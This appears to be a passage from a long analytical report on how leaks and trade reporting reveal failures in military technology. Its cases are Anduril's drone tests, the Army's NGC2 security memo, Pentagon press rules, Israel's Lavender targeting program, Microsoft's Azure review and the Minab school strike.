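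These events had different kinds of causes, and the evidence for the causes also varies:

| Event | Reported cause | Who gave the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Early Ghost drones fail in Ukraine | Jamming, which the design did not handle well | Several anonymous people; Anduril agrees that jamming was a problem |
| Ghost X crashes in Germany, early 2025 | Mechanical: a rotor | Anduril |
| Boats idle off California, May 2025 | Software configuration and bad guidance from the company | Four sailors, in writing |
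| Drone boat capsizes support boat, June 2025 | An inadvertent command; software and human error | The Navy for the command; one anonymous person for the rest |
| Drone boats collide, July 2025 | Software and human error | One anonymous person |
| Two Altius drones crash in Florida, late 2025 | Not reported | Nobody |

Even where software was involved, it is not always clear what it did wrong. A boat that stops when it receives a command it cannot accept may be doing what its designers intended, in which case the mistake in May was in how somebody had set it up. In the July collision, a software fault may explain why the Saronic boat stalled, but not why the BlackSea boat hit it. The Maritime Executive noted that the GARC can steer itself or run by remote control, so either its software or a person driving it failed to avoid a stationary object. The video does not show which, but a log of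 the boat's commands probably would.

Anduril's general answer was that the reported crashes were "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests, and that failures are a natural and intentional part of testing. This is a good argument about prototypes, because engineers who push a drone to its limits will crash more often, but also learn more, than those who fly it gently. A crash count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many flights there were, how demanding they were, and whether the same fault recurred. Reuters could not determine how many Altius test flights had failed. Anduril said the Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours, but gave no results.

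The argument is less convincing for products that a company already sells as finished. Anduril had described the Altius as battle-ready, said it could launch from the air, and shipped hundreds to Ukraine. On the day of the Florida demonstration, the Pentagon announced another purchase worth up to $50 million. The GARC was also in full production, with more than 100 delivered by August 2025. The argument also doesn't address the sailors' complaint about safety violations and bad guidance during the exercise, because an exercise can be dangerous for the people in it even if engineers learn a lot from it.

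Reuters' request for comment also prompted Anduril to publish a blog post about problems in testing the Altius, the Ghost and Lattice. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, had asked his followers on X that month whether the company should show more of its work behind the scenes, and two days later it posted a video of its new Omen drone crashing. Anduril is more open about this than most contractors, though it still chooses which crashes to show.

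### The memo on the Army's network

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is meant to give commanders and soldiers a shared, live picture of the battlefield by combining data from sensors, vehicles and units. Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. It boasted that the prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks later.

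On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the Army's information office and the official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed a memo that judged it "very high risk". Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* set out his three main findings:

- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance or need.
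- The system kept no log of what users did.
- Applications from outside companies were running on it without an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 possible flaws that somebody still had to assess.

The first two flaws made each other worse. For example, a soldier who needed only supply data could have opened classified intelligence, and nobody could have found out afterwards. An intruder who stole that soldier's login could have done the same. The unassessed applications gave intruders another possible way in, and Chiulli thought it likely that an adversary could gain "persistent undetectable access". The published passages do not report an actual break-in.

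If NGC2 gave a commander wrong information and he acted on it, investigators would also have trouble reconstructing what he had seen.

Breaking Defense obtained the memo and published its story on 1 October, 26 days after Chiulli signed it. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* reported that Chiulli had also criticised how the Army was managing the project, writing of an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

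The day before, Anduril had published an article about the prototype. It described soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, firing 26 live howitzer missions with the new system in seconds, while crews with the old equipment struggled with delays. Without the leak, the public would have had only the company's account. The two accounts could both be true, because a network can transmit a fire order quickly and still show it to the wrong people.

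Neither the Army nor the companies disputed that Chiulli had written the memo. Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot" and said that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which does not contradict the memo, since NGC2 combines software from many companies. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said that the review had helped the Army triage and mitigate the vulnerabilities. Triage means deciding which flaws to deal with first, so his statement does not establish that the Army had fixed them all.

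The later record partly supports the claim of progress. In GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*, a general said the Army was introducing controls that determine what people can open based on their identity and other attributes. Those controls would address the memo's main finding, but the general's statement does not show that the work was finished.

In May 2026 a whole division used NGC2 in an exercise that included cyber and electronic attacks. In June, the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) announced that the programme was moving from prototypes to delivery, with Anduril in charge of the shared data layer.

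By August 2026 NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers. An Army official told reporters that each one now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. During recent tests, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it. Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the system because of poor connections, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets. The Army has asked for $4 billion for fiscal 2027 to continue the work.

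On this evidence, the Army has a good answer on unvetted applications and a partial one on access. Its answer on logs is less clear, because the tools Axios described monitor applications, and neither Axios nor the Army's announcement mentioned a record of what users do. Both accounts are useful, but the Army wrote one and invited the reporters who wrote the other, so neither replaces a new assessment by the office that found the flaws.

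Chiulli's frankness does not seem to have ended his career. The U.S. Army website later listed him as acting chief information officer.

### What trade reporters add

Trade reporters follow the same few programmes for years, so people inside those programmes know whom to call. Several sources told DefenseScoop about the capsizing. Officials might have ignored the tip, but when the reporter put the details to the Navy, a spokesperson confirmed the time, the place and the accidental command. The Navy had expanded its drone boat tests in the area that spring and summer, and a reporter who knew this would have found the tip easier to believe and check.

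Technical knowledge also helps after a story has come out. The Maritime Executive identified both boats in the collision video by their appearance. Reuters checked a boat's hull number, its structure and the landscape behind it, and had two sources verify the footage. In January 2025, an Instagram account run by an Army veteran posted a video of a Ghost spinning out of control near soldiers. Reuters also established that this video came from an American exercise in Hohenfels, Germany, and got Anduril to explain the crash.

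The most valuable things these leaks provide are documents. No law required the Army to publish Chiulli's memo, the Navy to publish the sailors' warning, or the Air Force to publish its test summary. A reporter who didn't know these documents existed could not easily have requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. In each one, someone inside the military recorded a problem for colleagues before any reporter asked about it, which makes it better evidence than an anonymous recollection months later.

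Publishing a memo about security flaws could help an enemy, and the Army had a legitimate reason to keep the technical details private. But the published findings covered missing safeguards and numbers of flaws, not how to exploit any particular flaw.

### How leaks can mislead

Readers seldom learn why anonymous sources talk. When Reuters published its story on the boats, the Navy unit that buys them was under a review that could close it. In April the unit had celebrated a successful software demonstration in a LinkedIn post, and Colin Carroll, then chief of staff to the deputy defense secretary, had replied that he had a feeling "there are changes in this program's future". Officials who wanted to close the unit had a motive to describe its accidents, while its defenders had reason to blame the suppliers.

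The suppliers also compete with one another. A law passed in July 2025 included almost $5 billion for maritime autonomous systems, so an employee of one company could gain from a story about another's failure. There is no evidence that a rival leaked the collision video, and the video would show the same collision whoever leaked it. But a source's motives can affect which videos reach a reporter and which company gets the blame. Former Anduril employees, who were among Reuters' sources on the company's drones, may hold grudges but may also know the faults best.

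Investors also have a stake in leaked documents. Palantir's shares were down more than 7 percent on the afternoon that Reuters reported on the NGC2 memo. Price drops like this give contractors a strong reason to play down such documents and some traders a reason to exaggerate them.

Leaked documents also go out of date quickly. Chiulli described the prototype as it stood on 5 September, and by October the developers had been changing it for almost four more weeks. Anduril's complaint that the document was a snapshot was therefore reasonable. But a company can say this about almost any leaked assessment of software, and outsiders cannot check the claim unless officials release a newer assessment.

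Some errors arise when other outlets repeat a story. The Maritime Executive wrote that a "human participant" had sent the command that started the towed boat's engine, although the Navy had left open whether the cause was human or technical. Such errors can also favour the military. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) relied on Breaking Defense's story and Garciga's statement, but its headline went further than Garciga's statement. The AI Incident Database lists only DefenseScoop's report for the capsizing, so readers who rely on that entry will miss Reuters' later account of the software's role.

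Leaks are also a poor basis for comparing companies. Anduril may appear in so many of these stories because its products fail more often, because it tests more, or because it is famous and has many former employees. Distinguishing these explanations would require figures for all tests, and the published figures are not enough.

### The Pentagon's press rules

The Pentagon's October 2025 press rules applied to this kind of reporting. For decades, reporters who wanted a Pentagon pass had needed only a letter from their employer and a standard background check. From the early 2000s they also signed a one-page form with uncontroversial rules, such as wearing the badge above the waist. Veteran reporters and former officials knew of no pass the Pentagon had revoked because of a story. This history comes from *The New York Times Company v. Department of Defense* (2026), the March opinion in which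 Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down the rules.

The new policy let officials suspend or revoke the pass of anyone they judged a "security or safety risk". Receiving, publishing or soliciting sensitive information, even if it was unclassified, could count against a reporter in that judgement. Solicitation could include contacting particular employees directly or publishing a call for tips. A reporter who asked an Army employee for the NGC2 memo could therefore have lost their pass, whether or not the memo was classified.

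The Pentagon gave security reasons for the new policy. It had already restricted reporters' movements in the building in May 2025 to reduce "inadvertent and unauthorized disclosures". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the new policy was about reporters who encourage employees to break disclosure rules, and that reporters would not normally lose their passes for receiving and publishing unsolicited information. Reporters had to sign a statement that they understood the policy, but they did not have to agree with it. Even so, only one of the 56 outlets in the Pentagon Press Association signed, according to *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for journalists* (Singh, 2026).

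The Pentagon has an interest in stopping its employees from disclosing information that could get troops killed, but the policy went much further. The department recognises 113 categories of controlled unclassified information, and Friedman pointed out that reporters cannot know in advance whether an answer will fall into one of them. The government's lawyers argued that the rules covered only criminal solicitation, but the text did not contain that limit.

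The department's examples made the rules look less neutral. Laura Loomer, a pro-Trump activist with a new Pentagon pass, ran a tip line that the department considered permissible because it was general. The department considered *The Washington Post*'s tip line a violation because it addressed military personnel and Pentagon employees. The department had not identified any security breach that made the rules necessary. Friedman held that the rules were too vague and discriminated against reporters for their views, and he ordered the Pentagon to return the passes of seven *New York Times* journalists.

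Three days later the Pentagon announced revised rules. On 9 April Friedman blocked their reworded ban on soliciting information and their requirement for escorts, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Pete Hegseth restricts journalists' access inside Pentagon*. On 27 April an appeals panel let the Pentagon require escorts during its appeal, because they further "important national security interests", according to RCFP's *Federal judge* (2026). The *Times* filed a second suit in May, and in June Friedman halted the escort requirement again.

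On 16 July the appeals court reinstated the escort rules. It thought the Pentagon would probably win its argument that requiring escorts for all journalists is not serious enough to count as unlawful retaliation. The order is temporary, and the court agreed to speed up the appeal. Under these rulings reporters need escorts inside the building, but the Pentagon may not enforce its ban on soliciting information.

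It is hard to measure how much the rules reduced reporting on failed weapons. *The Wall Street Journal* published the sailors' warning, and Reuters reported the Altius crashes, after nearly all established outlets had given up their passes. Reporters can evidently still obtain documents without a pass, but both stories depended on people and tests far from the Pentagon. The loss of hallway conversations matters more for reporting on senior officials. *The New York Times* has kept covering the department, though the court found that this had become harder.

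Pressure on sources could do more damage than restrictions on reporters. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports that Hegseth has joined President Trump in taking steps to intimidate leakers. An engineer who fears a leak inquiry may not call a reporter. But insiders who can no longer complain anonymously to the inspector general may decide it is safer to call a reporter anonymously.

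## Intelligence officers' accounts of Israel's Lavender system

Lavender is a program that scored people in Gaza for likely membership of armed groups. Most of what the public knows about it comes from Israeli officers who spoke anonymously, whereas the leaks about drone boats and the US Army's network came with videos and documents. The officers said that the program did not break down but marked the wrong person about one time in ten, and that the army knew this when it decided to rely on it.

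### What the officers described

Six intelligence officers spoke to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which the Hebrew-language site Local Call also published. All had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and had first-hand experience of using AI to find people to kill.

The military gave the program data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned which characteristics these members shared, then looked for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target. A senior officer, whom the article calls B., said the list reached 37,000 people at its peak, but that the number kept changing with "where you set the bar".

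In earlier wars, the army's human targets were all senior commanders, and officers investigated each one individually. After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, whatever his rank, which meant tens of thousands of people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and judged that the program was correct in 90 percent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the intelligence behind each name.

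B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, checking that the target was a man. The armed wings have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. This check could not catch a civilian man whom Lavender had wrongly marked as a militant.

The officers knew that Lavender sometimes mistakenly marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who had the same name and nickname as a militant. According to B., most mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. A source who had worked with the data science team said that the training data counted some civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives". A program trained on such data will mark more people who communicate like civil defence workers, even when it is working as designed. The army accepted these errors, so this was a failure it had decided to tolerate rather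 than unexpected misbehaviour.

### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces published its reply to the *Guardian* on its website. It said the "system" was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and was "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict who is one. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the definitions in international law, and that it assesses the military advantage and expected harm to civilians for each target. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

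The military's account of its directives does not directly contradict the officers, who described what analysts did rather than what they were required to do. The denial that the military tries to predict who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, described a machine that rates people by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. He said the military had first used the machine in Gaza in May 2021.

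Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that this machine was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology, and identified the method in the lecture as "positive unlabeled learning". The program learns from examples of people whom the military considers militants, while everyone else is unlabelled because nobody has established whether they are militants. It may therefore treat habits that many innocent people share as signs of militancy. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander, suggested some such signs, including frequently changing phones or addresses and being in a chat group with a known militant.

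Israeli media had reported on the lecture at the time, so people who followed the coverage could have known for a year that the military had a system of this kind. The error rate and the 20-second checks became public only when the officers described them, about five and a half months after the army approved the lists.

### Reading a leaked error rate

Together, the two figures suggest that Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, or 10 percent of 37,000. This is a reasonable first estimate, but it depends on several facts that nobody outside the military knows.

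Sampling error alone makes the number of errors uncertain. If the staff checked 300 people and found a 10% error rate, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 300), or about 3.4 percentage points either way. The true number of errors could easily be anywhere from 2,400 to 5,000.

The threshold matters more. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower ratings, who are less likely to be militants if the program works at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff drew their sample from a list of 20,000 people, 10 percent of whom were listed wrongly. If officers then lower the threshold and add 17,000 people, 30 percent of whom are listed wrongly, the full list contains 2,000 + 5,100 = 7,100 errors, or 19 percent, even though the sample check was accurate when the staff did it.

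The 10 percent error rate also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. +972 Magazine reports that they checked whether each person had an "affiliation with Hamas", but later states that 10 percent of the targets were not members of Hamas's military wing, which is a different test. Hamas governed Gaza, so a police officer might be affiliated with it without belonging to its armed wing. If one in five of the 33,300 people whom the checkers would have counted as correct were such affiliates, about 10,400 people in total would have been wrongly marked as fighters. The checkers were also intelligence staff of the army that wanted the targets, and no published account explains what evidence they used.

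Checking the people the program marked cannot show how many militants it missed. With 33,300 militants correctly marked, it would have missed 6,700 if there were 40,000 militants in Gaza, and 26,700 if there were 60,000. The reported error rate would be 10 percent in both cases.

The 10 percent figure is the relevant one for an officer deciding whether to bomb a marked person's house, because the officer needs to know how often marked people are militants. An official could make the same 3,700 errors sound negligible by saying, accurately, that the program wrongly marked only 0.16 percent of the 2.3 million residents.

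The 3,700 figure does not measure deaths either. The military may not have attacked everyone on the list, and it often bombed those it did attack at home with their families. Two of the officers said the army had permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Strikes on people Lavender had marked correctly could therefore also kill many civilians.

The officers described only one sample check, early in the war. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the British defence think tank RUSI, pointed out in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that there was no sign that the military fed the results of strikes back into its models. +972 Magazine had reported that the army stopped assessing the damage after strikes on junior militants. If so, the military may not know how the error rate changed after that check.

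### How good is the evidence?

The six officers agreed on the main facts, and some of them defended the program. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had just lost a friend, and another officer argued that checking every junior militant was not worth the time. Officers who held these views had little reason to invent faults in the program.

The officers disagreed on some details. One put the permitted number of civilian deaths at 15 and another at 20. An officer called E. said the army bombed junior militants on a large scale for no more than the first two weeks of the war, but other sources said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war. The officers may have misremembered the dates, or different units may have done different things. A log of who approved each target, and when, would resolve this.

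Nobody has published such a log, the results of the sample check or an outside audit. Sylvia wrote that outsiders could not fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems, though he thought the number of strikes made it less likely that people had thoroughly analysed every target. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military had used the program.

Fortune (2024) reported that +972 Magazine had shared the officers' accounts with the *Guardian*, so the *Guardian*'s coverage of Lavender adds little independent confirmation. *The Washington Post* did more to test the story, using documents and interviews with more than a dozen people in an investigation that the NZ Herald republished in December 2024. Three of those people confirmed that Lavender scored people, and the *Post*'s sources listed much the same suspicious habits as Sariel's book. One intelligence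 officer spoke only anonymously because Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without government approval.

| | Officers who spoke to +972 Magazine | The *Post*'s account | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Rates people from 1 to 100 | Gives people a percentage score | Cross-references intelligence; does not predict who is a terrorist |
| Checks on a marked person | About 20 seconds, to confirm that he is male | Three minutes to five hours for many analysts; sometimes only that he is male | An independent examination by an analyst |
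| Civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | Up to 15 or 20 | About 15, according to soldiers' testimonies to the group Breaking the Silence | No fixed number; an assessment for each target |

The *Post* also found that analysts once needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction by Lavender. The military reduced this to one at the start of the war, and some soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without any such intelligence. This supports the claim that the military relaxed its checks, but the longer vetting times suggest that the 20 seconds B. described were not typical of every unit. Both publications' sources are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether some people spoke to both.

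The military told the *Post* that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made the process more accurate, but it published no figures that would let anyone check this. It has been more willing to publicise its speed. In November 2023 it announced that the Gospel, a related system that proposes buildings and other sites to attack, had helped it strike 12,000 targets.

A former senior official said that reports to the military's leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from a human analyst or an algorithm. Another doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew. If they are right, some senior officers could not have exposed an error by Lavender, because they would not have known that Lavender was involved.

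In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what looked like operational data that the Israeli military had accidentally exposed in the source code of its public evacuation website. For each of 620 blocks of Gaza, the data listed the number of attacks and population figures that matched a census from ten years earlier. The data seem to belong to a tool for tracking evacuation and estimating civilian harm, not to Lavender, and Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used them for.

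### What Microsoft could see

The military's suppliers also have records. In February 2025 the Associated Press found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had risen steeply after 7 October (Fortune, 2025). In May, Microsoft (2025) responded to such reports and to its employees' concerns. It said an internal review and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its AI or its cloud platform, Azure, to harm people in Gaza. Fortune reported that the statement appeared to be the company's first public acknowledgement of its deep involvement in the war.

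On 6 August the *Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Davies and Abraham (2026) later wrote in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that the system let officers play back and analyse millions of calls made each day. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

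This case involved surveillance, not a system failure. Microsoft acted because its terms of service forbid customers to use its cloud for mass surveillance of civilians. In its published findings, Microsoft did not mention Lavender or establish whether the military used the recordings to choose targets.

Microsoft learned from its own financial statements, internal documents and employees' messages how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that the ministry was using AI services. Because of its privacy commitments, it did not open the ministry's files. It also could not see software that the ministry ran on its own servers, or the government cloud that other companies supplied. Smith acknowledged that the *Guardian*'s sources had information that Microsoft could not access. The limits of a supplier's knowledge came up again in 2026, over military use of Anthropic's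 model Claude.

Another weakness of the first review was that it relied partly on what employees chose to disclose. After the August story, senior executives worried that some staff in Israel had concealed what they knew, according to a *Guardian* report excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. IHRB, a research institute on business and human rights, concluded in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel left after an internal investigation into the subsidiary's work with the defence ministry, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*.

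Press reporting and the supplier's records were therefore most useful together. Microsoft said that the August story contained "additional and precise allegations", so the lawyers knew what to look for. Within 50 days, they found support in the company's records for some of the anonymous sources' claims. No outside body has been able to check the claims about Lavender in this way, because the military holds the relevant records.

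Withdrawing the services may not have ended the surveillance. Intelligence sources told the *Guardian* that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to another excerpt from the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, left the findings unchanged and confirmed that the company still sells software, cloud services and AI, including translation, to the ministry. Davies and Abraham noted that the summary did not mention the departures in Israel. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, and it has given employees a way to anonymously report suspected misuse of its technology. It is also reviewing how it manages employees who hold security clearances from foreign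 governments. They may know the most about a military project, but the law may forbid them to tell Microsoft's headquarters about it.

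## The strike on a school in Minab, Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Satellite images, videos and survivors gave outsiders much better evidence of this strike than they had of Lavender's errors. Within two weeks, they knew that American investigators held US forces responsible. But nine months later, the public still did not know whether AI had helped to make the school a target.

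### Identifying the missile

The provincial governor said the strike came at about 10:45 a.m., around an hour after the bombing of Iran began. But in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, Abdollah Karyanipak, a municipal worker who lost two sons, said he reached the school at about 11:20, after a call asking parents to fetch their children, and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. A satellite image from about 10:30 shows no damage, which is consistent with both accounts. The missile's launch record would show the exact time.

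The death toll is also uncertain. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), a story from the broadcaster NPR, reported at least 165 deaths. Iranian officials later put the number above 175, and a group of American senators wrote that about 120 of the dead were children. News reports that give a source for the totals usually cite Iranian officials or state media.

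At first, nobody took responsibility. Hegseth said on 4 March that he could say only that the Pentagon was investigating. Israel's military said it had checked several times and found no connection between its forces and the strike. NPR was the first news organisation to report that the strike seemed to be part of an attack with precision weapons, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026).

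On 5 March Reuters reported that American military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. Three days later, a new video appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school, according to eight munitions experts who reviewed it for The Washington Post. The US Navy fires Tomahawks, and neither Iran nor Israel has any. President Trump nevertheless suggested on 9 March that Iran might have fired the missile, calling the Tomahawk "very generic". The next day, Hegseth accused Iran of launching missiles from schools and hospitals.

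On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported the inquiry's preliminary finding that the United States was at fault. Officials gave NPR and The Washington Post similar accounts, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cites two officials who said the same. Some of these anonymous sources may have been the same people, but the missile in the video supports their accounts.

Outsiders also used information available without a security clearance to work out how someone could have mistaken the school for a military site. It had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Satellite images show that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings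 from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that archived copies of the school's website also placed it next to the Guard's compound.

If Reuters' story of 5 March counts as the first reliable account of who was responsible, that information took five days to reach the public. The cause has taken much longer to establish.

### An inquiry without a published report

The Pentagon's inquiry began quickly, but its findings have stayed inside the government:

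- On 13 March Hegseth announced a full investigation, in what The Spokesman-Review's *Hegseth vows thorough probe of school strike that Trump blamed on Iran* called a rare split with the president. He said that its leader came from outside Central Command, the headquarters that directs American operations in the Middle East. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he promised, according to NDTV's *Pete Hegseth Refuses To Answer Questions On Iran School Strike*.
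- In April the investigating officer submitted a first version. Central Command had held on to it since then, according to a CNN report from July that KEYT carried.
- On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that the investigation was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported. He also told Congress that month that the inquiry was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base.
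- In June NBC News reported that the public might never see the findings, in a story that appeared again as Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*. If the Pentagon classified the report, far fewer people could read it. Trump said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us."
- On 13 July a Pentagon official told Reuters that the investigation was still going on.
- On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would stay unpublished until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest. This is the account in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which adds that the report had been all but finished for months.
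- By 26 November, more than three weeks after the elections, the Pentagon had still published nothing, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. There was no sign of a release by 5 December.

The reported election delay should be treated with some caution. Common Dreams published the same story on the same day in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), but both it and Crust News are strongly critical of the administration and probably relied on Bloomberg's reporting. The Pentagon published nothing before the elections, which fits the story but does not prove the motive, especially as the Pentagon's report did not appear afterwards either.

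The Pentagon had reasons to take its time. Officials expected the inquiry to last months because investigators had to interview everyone from the planners to the people who carried out the strike. The war was also continuing, and a full report might reveal how the United States finds its targets. These reasons could justify removing details from the public version, but they do not explain why members of Congress with security clearances also had to wait. In 1991, 100 days after the failure at Dhahran, the Army publicly described its investigation. On 5 December 2026, 280 days after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had published no comparable account.

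### What Congress asked for

Members of Congress asked about AI early on. In a letter of 11 March, published by Senator Peters's office (2026), 46 senators asked Hegseth whether his forces had used AI tools to plan or carry out the strikes on the school. They also asked how people verified AI-generated targets, requested a copy of the procedures, and wanted answers within a week. They did not name Maven, the targeting system the Pentagon was using in the war. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress also wrote to Hegseth about the extent of AI use in Iran.

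On 27 March, about two dozen senators asked Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, for an investigation with a report and a public hearing. In their letter, which Senator Warnock's office (2026) published, they also asked what part, if any, AI had played in selecting the target. They could not order an investigation themselves because the committee's chairman belonged to the other party.

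Republicans were divided. Local 10's *The Latest* (2026) reported that Senator Kevin Cramer wanted the military to "get to the bottom of it" and admit fault if it was responsible. Senator Lindsey Graham did not support an independent investigation and said, "These things happen in war."

In June, senators from both parties agreed to use the annual defence bill to put pressure on Hegseth. The bill would limit him to 25 percent of his office's travel funds until he submitted unredacted investigations of several incidents that harmed civilians, including the Minab strike. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026) took this as a sign of frustration in both parties. The news agency AP reported that a Senate committee had approved the bill and sent it to the full Senate.

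The limit would take effect only if the bill became law. The bill would also require Hegseth to send the investigations to the armed services committees, but it would not require their publication. Congress could therefore receive the Maven records without the public seeing them.

On 13 July, 25 senators gave the Pentagon a week to finish the investigation. They asked for the complete report, an unclassified version for the public, a briefing and a plan to prevent similar mistakes. Their letter (Senator Schiff's office, 2026) does not mention AI. The senators concentrated on an old database and a missed note, which press reports had already pointed to. Unless the full report covers the software, the Pentagon could meet all four requests and still leave the earlier questions about AI unanswered.

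### An old entry, a missed note and ignored warnings

The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of places the United States might attack. Each has an identification number and an agency responsible for keeping its information up to date. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for the Minab site's information.

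Central Command officers created the coordinates for the strike from the agency's outdated data, according to The New York Times, as quoted by Futurism. The newspaper said the agency may have neglected the data because it had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles and to China and North Korea than to Iran's navy.

In 2019, an analyst noted that the site had changed, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst entered the note in a digital tool that was not connected to the targeting database. Other people reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody updated the database, the senators wrote in July, citing press reports. According to Senator Gallego's office, the planners worked from images that were several years old and did not show a school.

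There may also have been warnings shortly before the strike. Press reports in July alleged that the system contained warnings about out-of-date intelligence and that senior commanders ignored them for the sake of "expediency".

An analyst could have failed to get a correction into the database, later reviewers could have missed the same change, and commanders could then have dismissed a general warning about old intelligence. But if nobody warned the commanders, most of the blame lies with the people who maintained the database and failed to connect it to the analysts' notes. The commanders bear much more of the blame if they received warnings and had weeks to act on them.

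The evidence that warnings were ignored is weaker than the evidence that the target data were old. The senators, who had not seen the investigation, repeated the allegation from the press and added "if accurate". Several news organisations had reported since March that the target data were out of date, and the satellite images show that the school had been separate from the base for a decade.

The first anonymous accounts also differed on what the Americans had meant to hit. One person told The Washington Post that the military had identified the school building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether the missile had missed it or officials had mistaken the school for it. If the missile missed, the school's entry in the database would not explain the strike. The later reports about an overlooked note and old images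 fit a mislabeled target better than a missile that missed.

### What Maven did in the war

Project Maven began with image recognition, but Palantir's Maven Smart System also combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explained at a Palantir conference in March that the system can also identify the unit best placed to strike a target and propose a route and weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes his talk.

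The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance while the military was planning the war. By O'Connor's count, American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

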